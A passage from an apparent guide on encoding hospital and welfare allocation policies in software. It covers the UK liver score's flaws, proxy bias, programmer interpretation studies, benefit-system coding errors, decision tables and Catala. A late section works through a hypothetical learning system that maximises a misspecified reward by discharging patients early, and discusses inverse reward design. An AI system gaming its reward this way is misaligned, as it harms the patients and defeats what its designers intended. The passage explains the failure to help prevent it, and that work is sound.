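|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by UKELD and by the formulas used in the United States and in Eurotransplant, an organ exchange covering several European countries. Yet the older group's median score was almost twice as high. Some older patients could reach a score that made an offer likely with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60 to reach such a score. This supports the direction of Trivedi's claim, but it shows only that many younger patients needed to be extremely ill, which is weaker than "impossible".

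The table also shows where the gap comes from. The two groups differ by only 26 days in predicted survival with a transplant, but by 598 days without one. About 85% of recipients survive for five years, so predicted survival with a transplant is similar for nearly everyone, and the ranking depends mostly on predicted survival without one. As a result, the score that NHSBT introduced to measure benefit mostly measured need. One-year survival had the same flaw in the American lung simulations.

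*National Liver Offering Scheme*, a paper that NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians wrote for the Liver Advisory Group in May 2020, lists which facts were statistically significant in an updated set of patients. The patient's age helped to predict survival on the waiting list, but not survival after a transplant.

So the cap can't be the whole explanation. The score assumes that, without a transplant, a 65-year-old would die far sooner than a 35-year-old with equally bad blood results. That could be right. After the scheme began, death rates on the waiting list became equal across age groups, which suggests that older patients had been dying at a higher rate before and that the software had detected a real need.

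But the predicted survival without a transplant could also be too high. Waiting-list records stop when a patient gets a transplant, so they don't show how long the patient would have lived without one. Suppose centres under the old rules quickly found livers for young patients who were getting worse. The young patients left on the list would then be the stable ones, and a model based on them would underestimate how dangerous waiting is for young patients. We can't tell from the published figures how much of the gap is due to this. It matters for the repair because a longer time horizon would deal with the cap but wouldn't correct a mistaken prediction about waiting.

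### Patients with cancer

According to AI Snake Oil, the software predicted that a patient with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. A longer predicted life without a transplant means a smaller predicted benefit from one, so patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score in the first three years. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) raised the problem in The Lancet in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*.

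The likely cause is that the software used separate equations for the two groups. NHSBT's statisticians had fitted one to 3,859 registrations of patients without cancer from 2006 to 2012, and the other to 660 registrations of patients with cancer from 2009 to 2012. The patients in the smaller group may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each equation could describe its own group well, and a doctor reading the coefficients would see nothing wrong. The absurdity appears only when someone changes the cancer field for a single patient and compares the two results.

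According to a reader's comment under the AI Snake Oil essay, Raj and colleagues replied in The Lancet that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That may be a good reason to give some of them lower priority, but it doesn't justify predicting that cancer lengthens a patient's life.

Decades ago, researchers built a medical model that made this kind of mistake. It predicted fewer complications from pneumonia in patients with asthma. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they got better treatment. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed intensive care, they would have denied these patients the treatment that kept them safe. In this case, someone noticed the problem before anyone used the model.

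### Updating the estimates

The liver scheme's monitoring committee had noticed the shortage of offers to cancer patients by November 2019, when the Liver Advisory Group agreed to review it. The statisticians then recalculated both predictions using patients from 2010 to 2016, which almost doubled the number of cancer registrations to 1,234. A working group of clinicians and others compared the new scores with clinical opinion and accepted the results for patients with cancer, but not for those without.

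The statisticians suspected that the problem lay in the prediction of survival on the waiting list, because fewer patients had been dying there in recent years. When a health system gets better at transplanting people before they die, its records contain fewer deaths, and a model based on those records will predict that waiting is safer. The patients who benefited from urgent treatment then look less urgent. Adding the latest data every year could therefore make the score worse.

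The statisticians then tested a longer span of data, and NHSBT began using new estimates on 4 October 2022, almost three years after the committee asked for a review. The new estimates corrected the bias against patients with cancer, according to AI Snake Oil, but left the effect of age in place.

A smaller change followed on 23 May 2023. Until then, the software had used whether patients without cancer were in hospital to help predict their survival. The *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, an October 2025 monitoring report by NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), records that NHSBT set this factor to zero after discussion by the monitoring committee and a core group of advisers, although it was statistically significant. From then on, two patients with the same test results got the same score whether they were on a ward or at home.

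The report mentions the decision without explaining it, but there are general reasons to distrust being in hospital as a factor. Whether a patient is in hospital depends partly on how ill they are, and partly on how many beds the hospital has and how far away the patient lives. If being in hospital raises a patient's score, doctors also have a reason to admit people who don't need it, so the factor can be a bad one to reward even if it predicts well. Anyone who removes such a factor should record why, since the next statistician to update the model will find it significant again and may put it back.

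Even a good equation can give the wrong score if its data are out of date. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* says that centres have to regularly send accurate information about every patient on the active list, because the software calculates the score from the latest update. A patient who has deteriorated since the last update will get a score that is too low.

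### The case for the score

NHSBT can cite lives saved in support of the score. Before the launch, Allen and colleagues simulated three ways of ranking the same patients: by predicted survival on the list, by predicted survival after a transplant, and by the difference between the two. They compared how many patients died on the list and how long patients lived, and judged the difference to be the best measure. This suggests that predicted survival after a transplant adds something to the score, though perhaps only a little.

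Allen and colleagues then compared real outcomes before and after the change. In the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and patients lived longer after joining it. Survival after transplants did not worsen. They conclude that the scheme achieved its objectives.

The longer record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant reports that, of adults who joined the non-urgent list before the scheme, 10% to 11% had died or become too ill to stay on it within a year. In the years since, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Over two years it went from 12% to 14% before the scheme to between 9% and 14% after it. In the worst years, then, patients did about as badly as before, although the pandemic disrupted part of this period. (So did an untested software change, for eight days in September 2019.)

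It is also unclear how much the score contributed to the early improvement, because NHSBT introduced the national list on the same day. A national list helps very ill people in regions with few donors, whatever formula it uses. AI Snake Oil tentatively attributes the fall in deaths to the national list and better measurement of need.

The critics and the defenders mostly measure different things. The scheme may have reduced deaths on the waiting list and still have gained fewer years of life than another formula would have. Deaths on the list are easy to count within two years of a launch, but the years that a 30-year-old would have gained take decades to show up. A monitoring report can therefore easily show success even if the patient group's warning was right.

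### The 2025 review

NHSBT formally reviewed the scheme. British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) announced in March that NHSBT was asking patients for their views as part of the review. Seven patient organisations replied jointly in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They accepted that fewer people were dying on the list. They asked NHSBT to consider years of life beyond the five-year limit, to review how much age counts, and to publish the calculation in a form patients can understand.

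They also asked for the score to account for quality of life while waiting, which no change to the time horizon can do. Patients described years of exhaustion, infections and itching that kept them from working or sleeping. One, who waited more than three years, wrote, "I wasn't living; I was existing." The score treats a day in that condition as equal to a day in good health. Since the younger patient in the invented pair is predicted to survive most of the next five years without a transplant, the score counts those years as a reason not to offer a liver, however miserable they are.

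By September 2025 the review had draft recommendations. PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors typically diagnose in young adults, set out its response in PSC Support's *NLOS*. By its account, the draft recommended:

- a score based on need, with measures of quality of life and clinical facts beyond those in UKELD
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable
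- one system for patients with chronic liver disease, cancer and variant syndromes, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses
- a calculator that lets people see their own scores, and a route of appeal.

The first recommendation changes both what the scheme tries to measure and how. It gives up ranking people by benefit, which had hardly affected the ranking in practice. That seems more honest than calling the score a measure of benefit while measuring need. But it won't direct livers to the people who would gain the most years, so that objection to the score remains. It also requires a way to score quality of life numerically, and the review found few validated tools for doing this in liver patients, a point the charity accepted.

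Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced at the end of 2025 that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe was already a critic of the scheme, having co-written the 2023 letter about implausible output. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* shows that in November 2025 the statisticians were still working out what the recommendations would do. It is unclear how many of the recommendations NHSBT had adopted by October 2026. Implementation may be slow, since PSC Support complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not reached the software.

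### Predicted cost as a measure of need

In the liver scheme, most of the harm came from the time horizon and the records. The choice of outcome can also cause harm by itself, as an American program shows. Health systems used it in the 2010s to find patients for care management, which gives people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. This looked reasonable, because ill people need more treatment and treatment costs money.

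*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the program's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically identified anyone in the top 3% of scores for the extra help. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, and white patients had 3.8. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions, largely because they had less access to care. A patient could therefore get a low score by being healthy or by being ill and going without treatment.

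To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the group that got help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation shows how many people the proxy had misranked, but not what a repaired program would achieve, since no program can predict illness perfectly.

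To repair the software, the researchers kept the hospital's data and changed the outcome that the model predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring 3% under a new model that predicted cost, and 26.7% under one that predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the manufacturer to test a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost on a national set of patients. With this score, the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients who had the same score fell by 84%.

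The number of chronic conditions is a proxy too. A condition only counts once a doctor has diagnosed it, so people who rarely see a doctor still look healthier than they are. The repaired score was a large improvement, but it probably still underestimated the needs of patients with the least access to care.

The original program did not use race, so a check of its inputs would have found nothing. AI Snake Oil criticizes the public information about the liver score for listing the score's inputs while giving much less attention to what it predicted. Deleting a sensitive input seldom fixes a bad proxy, because the software still predicts the same thing. If NHSBT removed age from the liver score but kept the five-year limit, the score would still not count anything a young patient gains after the fifth year.

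### A check for each proxy

Before a programmer codes an attribute, an analyst can write down four things about it: what the hospital means, what the software will measure, who gets the wrong rank when these differ, and a check that would show it. The first two rows below apply this to the liver score and the American program. The others are for the surgical committee:

| What the hospital means | What the software measures | Who gets the wrong rank | Check |
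|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained from a liver | Days gained within five years | Young patients, who gain most of their years later | Rank the same patients over 5, 10 and 20 years and see who moves |
| Need for extra care | Predicted spending | Ill people who get little treatment | Compare how ill people with equal scores are, group by group |
| Urgency of an operation | The surgeon's grade at referral | Patients who have got worse since then | Have a second surgeon grade 50 long-waiting patients again |
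| Time spent waiting | Days since the surgeon's decision to operate | Patients who waited months to see the surgeon | Count again from the family doctor's letter and list everyone past a year |
| Good use of theatre time | Share of minutes booked | Patients whose surgeons book accurately, if others book more time than they need | Compare booked minutes with actual minutes for each surgeon |

The committee has to supply the first column, and it should be specific enough for somebody to disagree with. "Benefit" is too vague, because it could mean years of life, years in good health or survival to the end of the month. If the committee hasn't chosen one of these, the analyst should send the question back to them.

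The third column is the hardest to fill in from an office. Patients, booking clerks and junior doctors often know who will lose out before any data exist, as the patient group did in 2015. The analyst can also look for people likely to lose out by taking a realistic patient record and changing one field at a time. If adding a cancer diagnosis lowers the patient's urgency, a doctor needs to explain the fall, and if there is no explanation, the equation is wrong.

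The committee should decide in advance what result would make it change the proxy. It might decide, for example, that if the second surgeon moves more than five of the 50 regraded patients up, the hospital will stop relying on the grade at referral and have every waiting patient reassessed every three months. Without a number agreed beforehand, the committee will be tempted to explain away whatever the check finds, especially once the software is nearly finished.

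## Turning the written policy into code

The surgical committee now has a form for its rule, a set of weights, and a list of what the software will measure. A programmer reads in the committee's record that a patient who reaches day 330 gets the next suitable slot, but finds nothing about when the count begins.

Suppose a family doctor refers a patient on 5 January and the surgeon decides to operate on 20 April. In August the patient asks the hospital to hold off for 30 days while she is abroad. On 1 December she has waited 330 days since the referral, or 225 since the surgeon's decision. Subtracting the 30 days gives 300 and 195. The committee's sentence therefore allows her guarantee to start on 1 December, 31 December, 16 March or 15 April.

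The rest of the theatre policy has similar gaps:

| What the policy leaves open | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| When the waiting clock starts | At the family doctor's referral | At the surgeon's decision to operate |
| Whether pauses count | The clock keeps running | The clock stops until the patient is available |
| How old an urgency score may be | The latest score counts, whatever its date | A score older than three months triggers a new assessment |
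| How ties break | The longer wait goes first | The database returns tied patients by record number |
| What happens when the next patient doesn't fit | Skip to someone who fits | Stop, and leave the time unused |

If each of the five gaps can be read in two ways, there are 32 possible programs, and all of them follow the written policy. Even the last gap can decide whether a patient gets an operation. If the tiered rule for the six theatre patients had stopped instead of skipping, D would not have had an operation and the theatre would have been empty for an hour.

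Whoever fills one of these gaps in the code is making policy, usually without knowing it.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues tested how much such programs can differ, using the speed limit, a law that seems to need no interpretation. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) lists the paper among those presented at Stanford Law School that April.

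According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre, the researchers asked 52 programmers to automate speed limit enforcement, using speeds recorded by a sensor in a real car. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) adds that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, and that the car was a Toyota Prius on a commute. The students also received a table of the route's speed limits and had two weeks to write a program that issued mock tickets.

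The students worked separately, in three groups. One group had to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. The third received a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

All 52 programs processed the same drive, which took about an hour. Some issued no tickets. Others issued more than 500, one for every sensor reading above the limit. The written specification reduced the differences between programs but did not eliminate them.

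Much of the spread came from whether the programmers counted each speeding reading as a separate offence or a run of consecutive readings as one. The law had never needed to specify this, because a police officer who sees a car speeding writes one ticket, whereas a sensor records the same car over and over. The programmers also had to decide whether to allow a margin over the speed limit, as most officers do.

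The surgical committee has written a rule with the same flaw. The committee will review the one-year guarantee early "if more than five patients pass day 365". If a nightly report adds one to a running count for every patient past day 365, a single overdue patient will trigger the review on the sixth night.

These students had no legal training and no colleague to consult. A hospital programmer can phone the committee with a question, but must first notice that something is unclear.

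### Lawyers and programmers working together

Adding an expert to the team seems the natural remedy. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Code-ifying the Law* by comparing nine teams of computer scientists with six that paired a computer scientist with a law student. Each team had up to five hours to turn part of the American bankruptcy code into an online tool that tells people whether the law applies to them.

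The excerpt lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including child support and debts from fraud. It also lists student loans, unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Courts all agree that each debt has to be considered separately, so someone with both child support and student loans needs an answer about each. Only two of the fifteen tools got this right, although it was supposed to be the easy part.

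One of those two came from one of the nine teams without a lawyer, and the other from one of the six teams with one. The numbers are too small to show that lawyers don't help, but they show that having one on the team isn't enough.

The computer scientists mostly thought the job was simple. They spent a median of 7 minutes researching the law, compared with 31 for the law students. Several teams concluded people could escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan. One pair remarked this didn't seem right, but decided that was the literal meaning. Others thought anyone who had ever paid child support couldn't file for bankruptcy, so their tools stopped asking questions as soon as a user mentioned it.

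The law students understood the statute better, and their teams made most of their errors in turning that understanding into code. Five of the six teams wrote down the design as an outline, a flowchart or something similar. A typical outline gave a question and the advice for a "yes", but the programmer had to guess whether the tool should then stop or go on to the next debt. Programmers trusted the outline even over spoken corrections from the person who had written it. When one law student pointed out that the tool jumped to the wrong question, the programmer answered that "if there's a problem, the problem's with the questions", and the team left the tool as it was.

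The teams didn't catch these errors in testing, because the law students regarded testing as the programmer's job and, in half of the mixed teams, took no part in it. One team did find an error, but its programmer reran the tool with slightly different answers, saw no error and declared the problem solved.

No team of computer scientists recognised that the phrase "undue hardship" was ambiguous. Six of the nine repeated it to the user, two borrowed a definition from an unrelated law, and one left it out, so its tool treated every student loan as impossible to cancel. The law students knew the tests that judges use, but five of the six mixed teams turned those tests into stricter requirements than the courts apply. The teams had to choose cut-offs for a web form, whereas a judge can weigh a borrower's whole situation.

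The surgical committee should expect the phrase "likely to die or suffer permanent harm within two weeks" to change when it is turned into code. A programmer can't code "likely", so it will probably become a tick box or a threshold, such as a predicted risk of 50%. Either may be reasonable, but a patient with a 40% risk of losing a leg would fall below that threshold, whereas a clinician might still tick the box.

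The participants were students and had only an afternoon, and the researchers caution against applying the results to large companies that have refined a product for years. A hospital analyst and a surgeon who meet a few times work under conditions closer to those of the study. In one of the two teams that succeeded, a computer scientist looked up the provision and persuaded a partner to drop a wrong reading of it. In the other, the law student read court decisions aloud, asked what each file of code did, and eventually wrote the design as a series of if-then statements. In both teams, the partners kept checking each other's understanding of the law.

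### Three failures in public benefits

Hospitals seldom publish the errors in their allocation code. Welfare agencies, whose software similarly applies a written policy to millions of cases, have had to disclose theirs, often in court.

#### Colorado

*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) reports that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that weren't in any law. Another denied it to pregnant women who were "not in an approved facility". Other errors gave food stamps to students who didn't qualify. The system also asked applicants for food assistance whether they were beggars, a word that wasn't in the legal rules.

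Citron found the errors in the release notes that the state issued whenever it corrected its rules. By then many other people had noticed problems. A newspaper reported the cancer rule in May 2005, but programmers didn't correct it until March 2007. A state audit in 2006 found at least one error in 72% of the food stamp applications it sampled and 41% of the Medicaid cases, although some of the errors may have been clerical. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) reports that Colorado repaid the federal government $9.4 million in 2008 for errors in processing food stamps.

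While waiting for corrections, Colorado's benefits staff entered false data to make the system produce the right answer. Officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. A booking clerk who raises a patient's pain score to get around a bad rule does the same thing, and an analyst who later studies those records will think the patient was in severe pain.

#### Arkansas

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care a disabled person on Medicaid should receive. The state then replaced their judgment with software that used a long questionnaire to sort people into groups and gave each group a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

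Legal aid lawyers sued. Brant Fries, a researcher who had helped develop the sorting method, testified in federal court that October, and *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) cites his testimony. The litigation revealed that the company installing the software had used a version that did not properly account for diabetes. The company had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which produced the wrong result for hundreds of people, most of whom lost hours.

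People receiving care could not have told from the letter stating their hours whether they had lost hours because the formula was strict or because the code was wrong. It took a lawsuit to get the formula and the code examined together.

#### The Medicaid renewals of 2023

During the pandemic, American states kept people enrolled in Medicaid without checking whether they still qualified. The checks resumed in spring 2023. Under federal rules, a state must first try to renew each person using data it already holds, such as wage records, and sends a form only to those it can't renew that way. Children qualify at higher family incomes than their parents, so a child often passes the automatic check when a parent fails.

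Many state systems applied the check to the household instead of the person. If one member failed, the system sent a form covering the whole family. If the family didn't return it, everyone lost coverage, including children whose eligibility the state could have confirmed without asking anyone.

In August 2023 the federal agency that oversees Medicaid told every state to check its system. By late September, 29 states and the District of Columbia had reported the error, and nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, were due to get their coverage back.

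A federal judge found a related fault in Tennessee's Medicaid system in 2024. The system often assigned people to the wrong households, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Slashdot's *$400 Million Algorithmic System Illegally Denied Thousands of Medicaid Benefits*.

The thirty states probably made the same error because of how their systems stored data, rather than through typing mistakes. Each family was stored as a single case, and it was presumably easiest to process one case at a time. A hospital database may likewise store one record per referral, so a patient who needs both hips replaced has two records. The programmer then has to decide whether the one-year guarantee covers the patient or each hip.

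#### How the errors came to light

In Colorado and Arkansas, people who had lost benefits complained, and lawyers or reporters took up their cases. A hospital can't rely on complaints to expose errors in its software. Someone whose benefits stop receives a letter, but a patient who is fourteenth on a theatre list doesn't know that the policy should have made them third. Citron suspects that errors in systems with less dramatic results are more likely to stay hidden for the same reason.

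The software can also influence the policy before anyone writes it. Citron reports that computer specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefit rules that would have been hard to automate. In New York, a drop-down menu for food stamps had no entry for immigrants who qualified as victims of domestic violence, so they could not apply. A surgeon's referral form can exclude a patient in the same way if its list of reasons for urgency omits permanent harm.

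### Decision tables

A decision table lists every combination of conditions that a rule depends on and gives a result for each. It takes no programming skill to read, and empty cells are easy to see. This one covers the surgical committee's guarantee:

| Death or permanent harm likely within two weeks? | Day 330 reached? | Operation fits the slot? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Yes | Gets the slot first |
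| Yes | Either | No | *The policy doesn't say* |
| No | Yes | Yes | Gets the slot next |
| No | Yes | No | Has first claim on the next slot that fits |
| No | No | Yes | Competes on score |
| No | No | No | Waits |

Three yes-or-no conditions make eight combinations, and the six rows cover them all because each "either" stands for both answers. The second row shows an important gap. If a patient could die within two weeks and the operation is too long for the slot, the hospital should presumably cancel something, but the committee has to decide what. Allowing a third answer, "not yet assessed", in the first column would raise the number of combinations to twelve and show another gap.

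A table like this considers one patient at a time, so it won't show what happens when two patients qualify for the same slot. It can also cover every case and still be wrong. Judging by the titles of its release notes, Colorado kept its rules in decision tables, and more than 900 of them were incorrect. But the format left a dated record of each correction, which made it possible to count them.

### Tracing clauses to code and back

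To catch rules that are complete but wrong, someone has to compare each one with the policy it came from. A trace is a table that makes this comparison routine. It connects each clause to an exact rule, the code that carries it out and the tests that check it:

| Policy clause | Exact rule | Code | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A patient who reaches day 330..." | Count from the surgeon's decision to operate and don't subtract pauses | `days_waited` | Day 329: no guarantee. Day 330, with a 30-day pause: guarantee |
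| "...gets the next suitable slot" | The operation fits and the surgeon is on duty | `slot_suits` | 120-minute operation, 60-minute slot: not suitable |
| None | Patients without a phone number go last | `contactable` | None |

Reading from left to right shows whether the programmer has left anything out, and reading from right to left shows whether anything has been added. In the last row, perhaps the booking screen crashed when a record had no phone number, and a programmer fixed it by moving those patients to the end. That was a sensible repair to the screen, but no clause in the policy supports putting patients without phones last. A trace read from right to left would have caught Colorado's question about beggars and made the Medicaid programmers look for a clause that allowed them to test whole households.

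The gaps get filled in the second column, so the committee should approve it line by line. That column also goes out of date fastest. If a programmer changes the code but not the table, the table becomes misleading. The simplest protection is to refuse any code change that doesn't name the clause it implements.

### Reading the code beside the policy

Someone who knows the policy should also look at the code, as the example of the law students who left it to their partners shows. Few surgeons will get much out of reading unfamiliar code, so it helps to go through it one patient at a time. The programmer puts the clause and the code side by side, and the surgeon describes a patient and predicts the result. The programmer then follows the code line by line to see whether it produces that result. If it doesn't, one of them has misunderstood something, and they should write down what it was before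 moving on.

The surgeon should pick the patients, because a programmer who has misread a clause tends to pick examples that fit the misreading. The surgeon should also see the final code. In the bankruptcy study, one law student drew a detailed flowchart, but the programmer dropped some of its messages and paths and added others.

A check that takes more work is to have a second person encode the policy without seeing the first version, then compare the results. Escher and Banovic (2020) audited a real screening tool for government benefits this way in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*. They wrote their own code from the eligibility guidelines, ran both programs on households modelled from census data, and looked at every case where the answers conflicted. They found major errors in the tool, with examples that anyone could reproduce.

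Disagreement between two versions is useful even if neither is wrong, because it often reveals a gap in the policy. Agreement does not prove that both are correct. Several of the bankruptcy teams independently invented the same student loan loophole, and comparing their tools would not have revealed it.

### Catala

Written policies usually state a general rule first and the exceptions afterwards. Most programming languages handle this badly. Suppose a programmer codes the committee's guarantee in the order in which the record states it:

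```
if days_waited >= 330:               group = 2
else if grave_harm_within_14_days:   group = 1
else:                                group = 3
```

Group 1 has priority over group 2. A patient who may die within two weeks is in group 1 on day 329, but on day 330 the first line applies and the patient drops to group 2. Each line matches the policy, and the only mistake is their order.

Some researchers have designed languages that follow the structure of legal texts more closely. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a language for French tax law that tries to reproduce the tax code "section by section, clause by clause". Catala, which researchers at the French computer science institute Inria and at Microsoft presented in 2021, has a similar aim and treats exceptions as a basic part of the language. Its programs contain the full text of the law, with the code for each passage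 directly beneath it, so that a lawyer and a programmer can work through them together.

In Catala, the guarantee looks roughly like this, with the policy in the lines that start with # and the declarations of the inputs left out:

```
# Patients compete on their scores.
scope Queue:
  label ordinary
  definition group equals 3

# A patient who reaches day 330 gets the next suitable slot.
scope Queue:
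  label guarantee
  exception ordinary
  definition group under condition days_waited >= 330
  consequence equals 2

# Only a patient likely to die or suffer permanent harm
# within two weeks goes first.
scope Queue:
  exception guarantee
  definition group under condition grave_harm_within_14_days
  consequence equals 1
```

Each block specifies which other block it overrides, so the order of the blocks in the file makes no difference. To find a patient's group, Catala checks the exceptions first and uses the general rule only if none applies. A patient on day 340 is in group 2, but a patient who may die within two weeks is in group 1 on any day.

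If the programmer had made both the guarantee and the danger of death exceptions to the ordinary rule, without ranking them, the program would stop and report a conflict for any patient who met both conditions. The ordinary program above would return an answer without reporting the conflict. Stopping would be inconvenient on a busy morning, but a test with one such patient would reveal the conflict beforehand, and the committee would then have to decide which exception takes priority.

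The designers tried Catala on French family benefits and found an error in the government's official calculator. This is encouraging evidence for the method, although the careful reading of the law that it requires probably also helped.

A hospital that uses Catala still has to define inputs such as `days_waited`. A program can state its exceptions clearly and still count from the wrong date. Few hospitals employ anyone who knows the language, though it can produce code in more common ones such as Python. A hospital that doesn't want to adopt Catala can use the same practices in another language. Programmers can put each clause of the policy above the code that implements it, write down which rule overrides which, and have the program report an error when two exceptions apply and neither outranks the other.

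### Language models as translators

A language model can turn a page of policy into working code in seconds, which tempts agencies that are short of staff. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, describes US state agencies that are experimenting with AI to administer benefits. One agency claimed that its system "taught itself all of the [state's] eligibility rules".

A claim like that doesn't establish accuracy. To check accuracy, the agency would need cases that experienced staff had worked out by hand, including unusual ones such as a child who qualifies when the parents don't. The state systems that failed in 2023 handled many ordinary families correctly, so a high score on typical cases would not have revealed their error.

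Caution is also needed because the sentence about day 330 gives no start date, and even a perfect model couldn't extract one from it. A model asked for code will have to choose a date, as the 52 programmers had to choose what counted as an offence. If it also writes the comments and tests, they will probably assume the same date, and the tests will pass even though nobody approved that date.

It therefore makes more sense to ask the model for gaps in the policy before asking for code. An analyst can give it the policy and ask it to list every point that two programmers might reasonably code differently, with an example of a patient affected by each. Some of its suggestions will be trivial, but a committee can dismiss those quickly. The analyst can also have several models encode the policy separately and look at the patients they rank differently. Models trained on mostly the same text may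 share a misreading, as the bankruptcy teams did, so their agreement shouldn't replace the surgeon's check.

Once the committee has filled the gaps, a model may save a lot of time in drafting the code and the trace. The committee should provide the expected test results, ideally before anyone has seen what the program does.

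## Giving priorities to learned systems and language models

Even when a language model drafts the code, the surgical committee ends up with a rule it can read and change, but some systems contain no such rule. The hospital supplies an objective, past examples or a page of instructions, and training or the model's interpretation determines who comes first. Nobody can then trace a clause of the hospital's policy to a line of code that carries it out. Learning from examples reproduces old habits, as the regression on past lung lists would have done. Objectives and instructions can produce errors that the committee won't see until it looks at the results.

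### Rewarding a system that learns by trial

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulation, and a formula called the reward function gives each one a numerical reward. Over many trials, the program settles on the strategy with the highest total reward it can find.

Suppose the invented hospital wants to free beds for people who are waiting, and a programmer rewards short stays:

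```
reward for each stay =  10 − days in bed
```

Patients recovering from a certain operation can go home on day 3 or day 5. Of those who leave on day 3, 30% fall ill again and come back for another 9 days, compared with 5% of those who leave on day 5. The software counts a return as a new stay, which earns 1 point.

| Patient goes home | Average reward | Average days in bed, including returns |
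|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | 7 + 0.30 × 1 = 7.30 | 3 + 0.30 × 9 = 5.70 |
| Day 5 | 5 + 0.05 × 1 = 5.05 | 5 + 0.05 × 9 = 5.45 |

The program will learn to send everyone home on day 3, even though this harms patients and uses more bed days. Nobody wrote a rule for early discharge, and a manager who read the reward function would see only the preference for short stays that the hospital asked for.

With these numbers, subtracting points for each return stops early discharge from earning more only if the penalty is at least 9 points. Even a large penalty does not apply when a patient goes to another hospital or dies at home. A bad weight in a composite score misranks some people, but a program that learns by trial keeps searching until it finds the actions that a bad reward scores too highly.

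### Treating the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests that a program should not take its reward function literally. In one example, an engineer expects her robot to encounter only grass and dirt, and rewards it for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which the reward function doesn't cover, and drives through it.

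Inverse reward design treats the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the setting she had in mind. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in that setting:

```
chance of writing this reward, if the true goal is G, is proportional to
    e^(β × how well the resulting behaviour serves G in the design setting)
```

The number β represents the designer's skill. The program starts with a range of possible goals and uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to those that would explain the stated reward. If two goals call for the same behaviour in the design setting, the stated reward is equally good evidence for both. The engineer's setting had no lava, so "avoid lava" and "ignore lava" remain equally likely, and a cautious program drives around lava.

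The same reasoning applies to a ward. Suppose the programmer repairs the discharge reward and tests it only on patients who have somebody at home. "Discharge patients who are fit" and "discharge patients who are fit and have help" would produce the same results in that test. The hospital then extends the program to a ward where many patients live alone. If discharging such a patient is worth 2 points under the first goal and −6 under the second, the average is −2, and the program should keep the patient or ask a member of staff.

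In simulated grid worlds, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this approach did substantially better than following the reward literally. In the harder versions, the designer had built no indicator for lava, but the robot still avoided it by reasoning from its raw observations. A hospital record that omits whether a patient lives alone gives a program no such clue. The calculation also takes a lot of computing, since in principle it covers every reward the designer might have written, so the researchers had to approximate it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires only a prior over the possible goals and a feasible way to update it, but somebody still has to supply both.

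Caution is also harder to define in a hospital. A robot can avoid lava by taking a few extra steps, but a program that keeps one patient in a bed may deny that bed to another patient. The most useful part of the idea for a hospital is probably the program's ability to detect an unfamiliar case and request human guidance.

### A language model that writes the objective

A language model can write a reward function from a manager's sentence, so the manager doesn't have to choose any numbers. Researchers have tried this with telephone calls made by ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Its health workers have time to phone only a few of the women at risk of dropping out.

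ARMMAN's scheduling software treats choosing which mothers to phone as a "restless multi-armed bandit" problem. Each mother either is or isn't listening to the messages, and this can change whether or not anyone phones her. The software estimates how much a call would help each mother and picks those for whom it would add the most reward. *Decisions and Deployment* (2026), a review of the project's five years, reports real-world benefits from the method. In earlier field results, lost engagement fell by about 30%, according to *A Decision-Language Model for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks in Public Health* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

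The standard reward is 1 for each mother who is listening and 0 for each who isn't, so it treats all mothers alike. Staff sometimes want to favour a particular group, for example when the programme reaches a new region. Behari and colleagues built a system that takes such a request in plain English:

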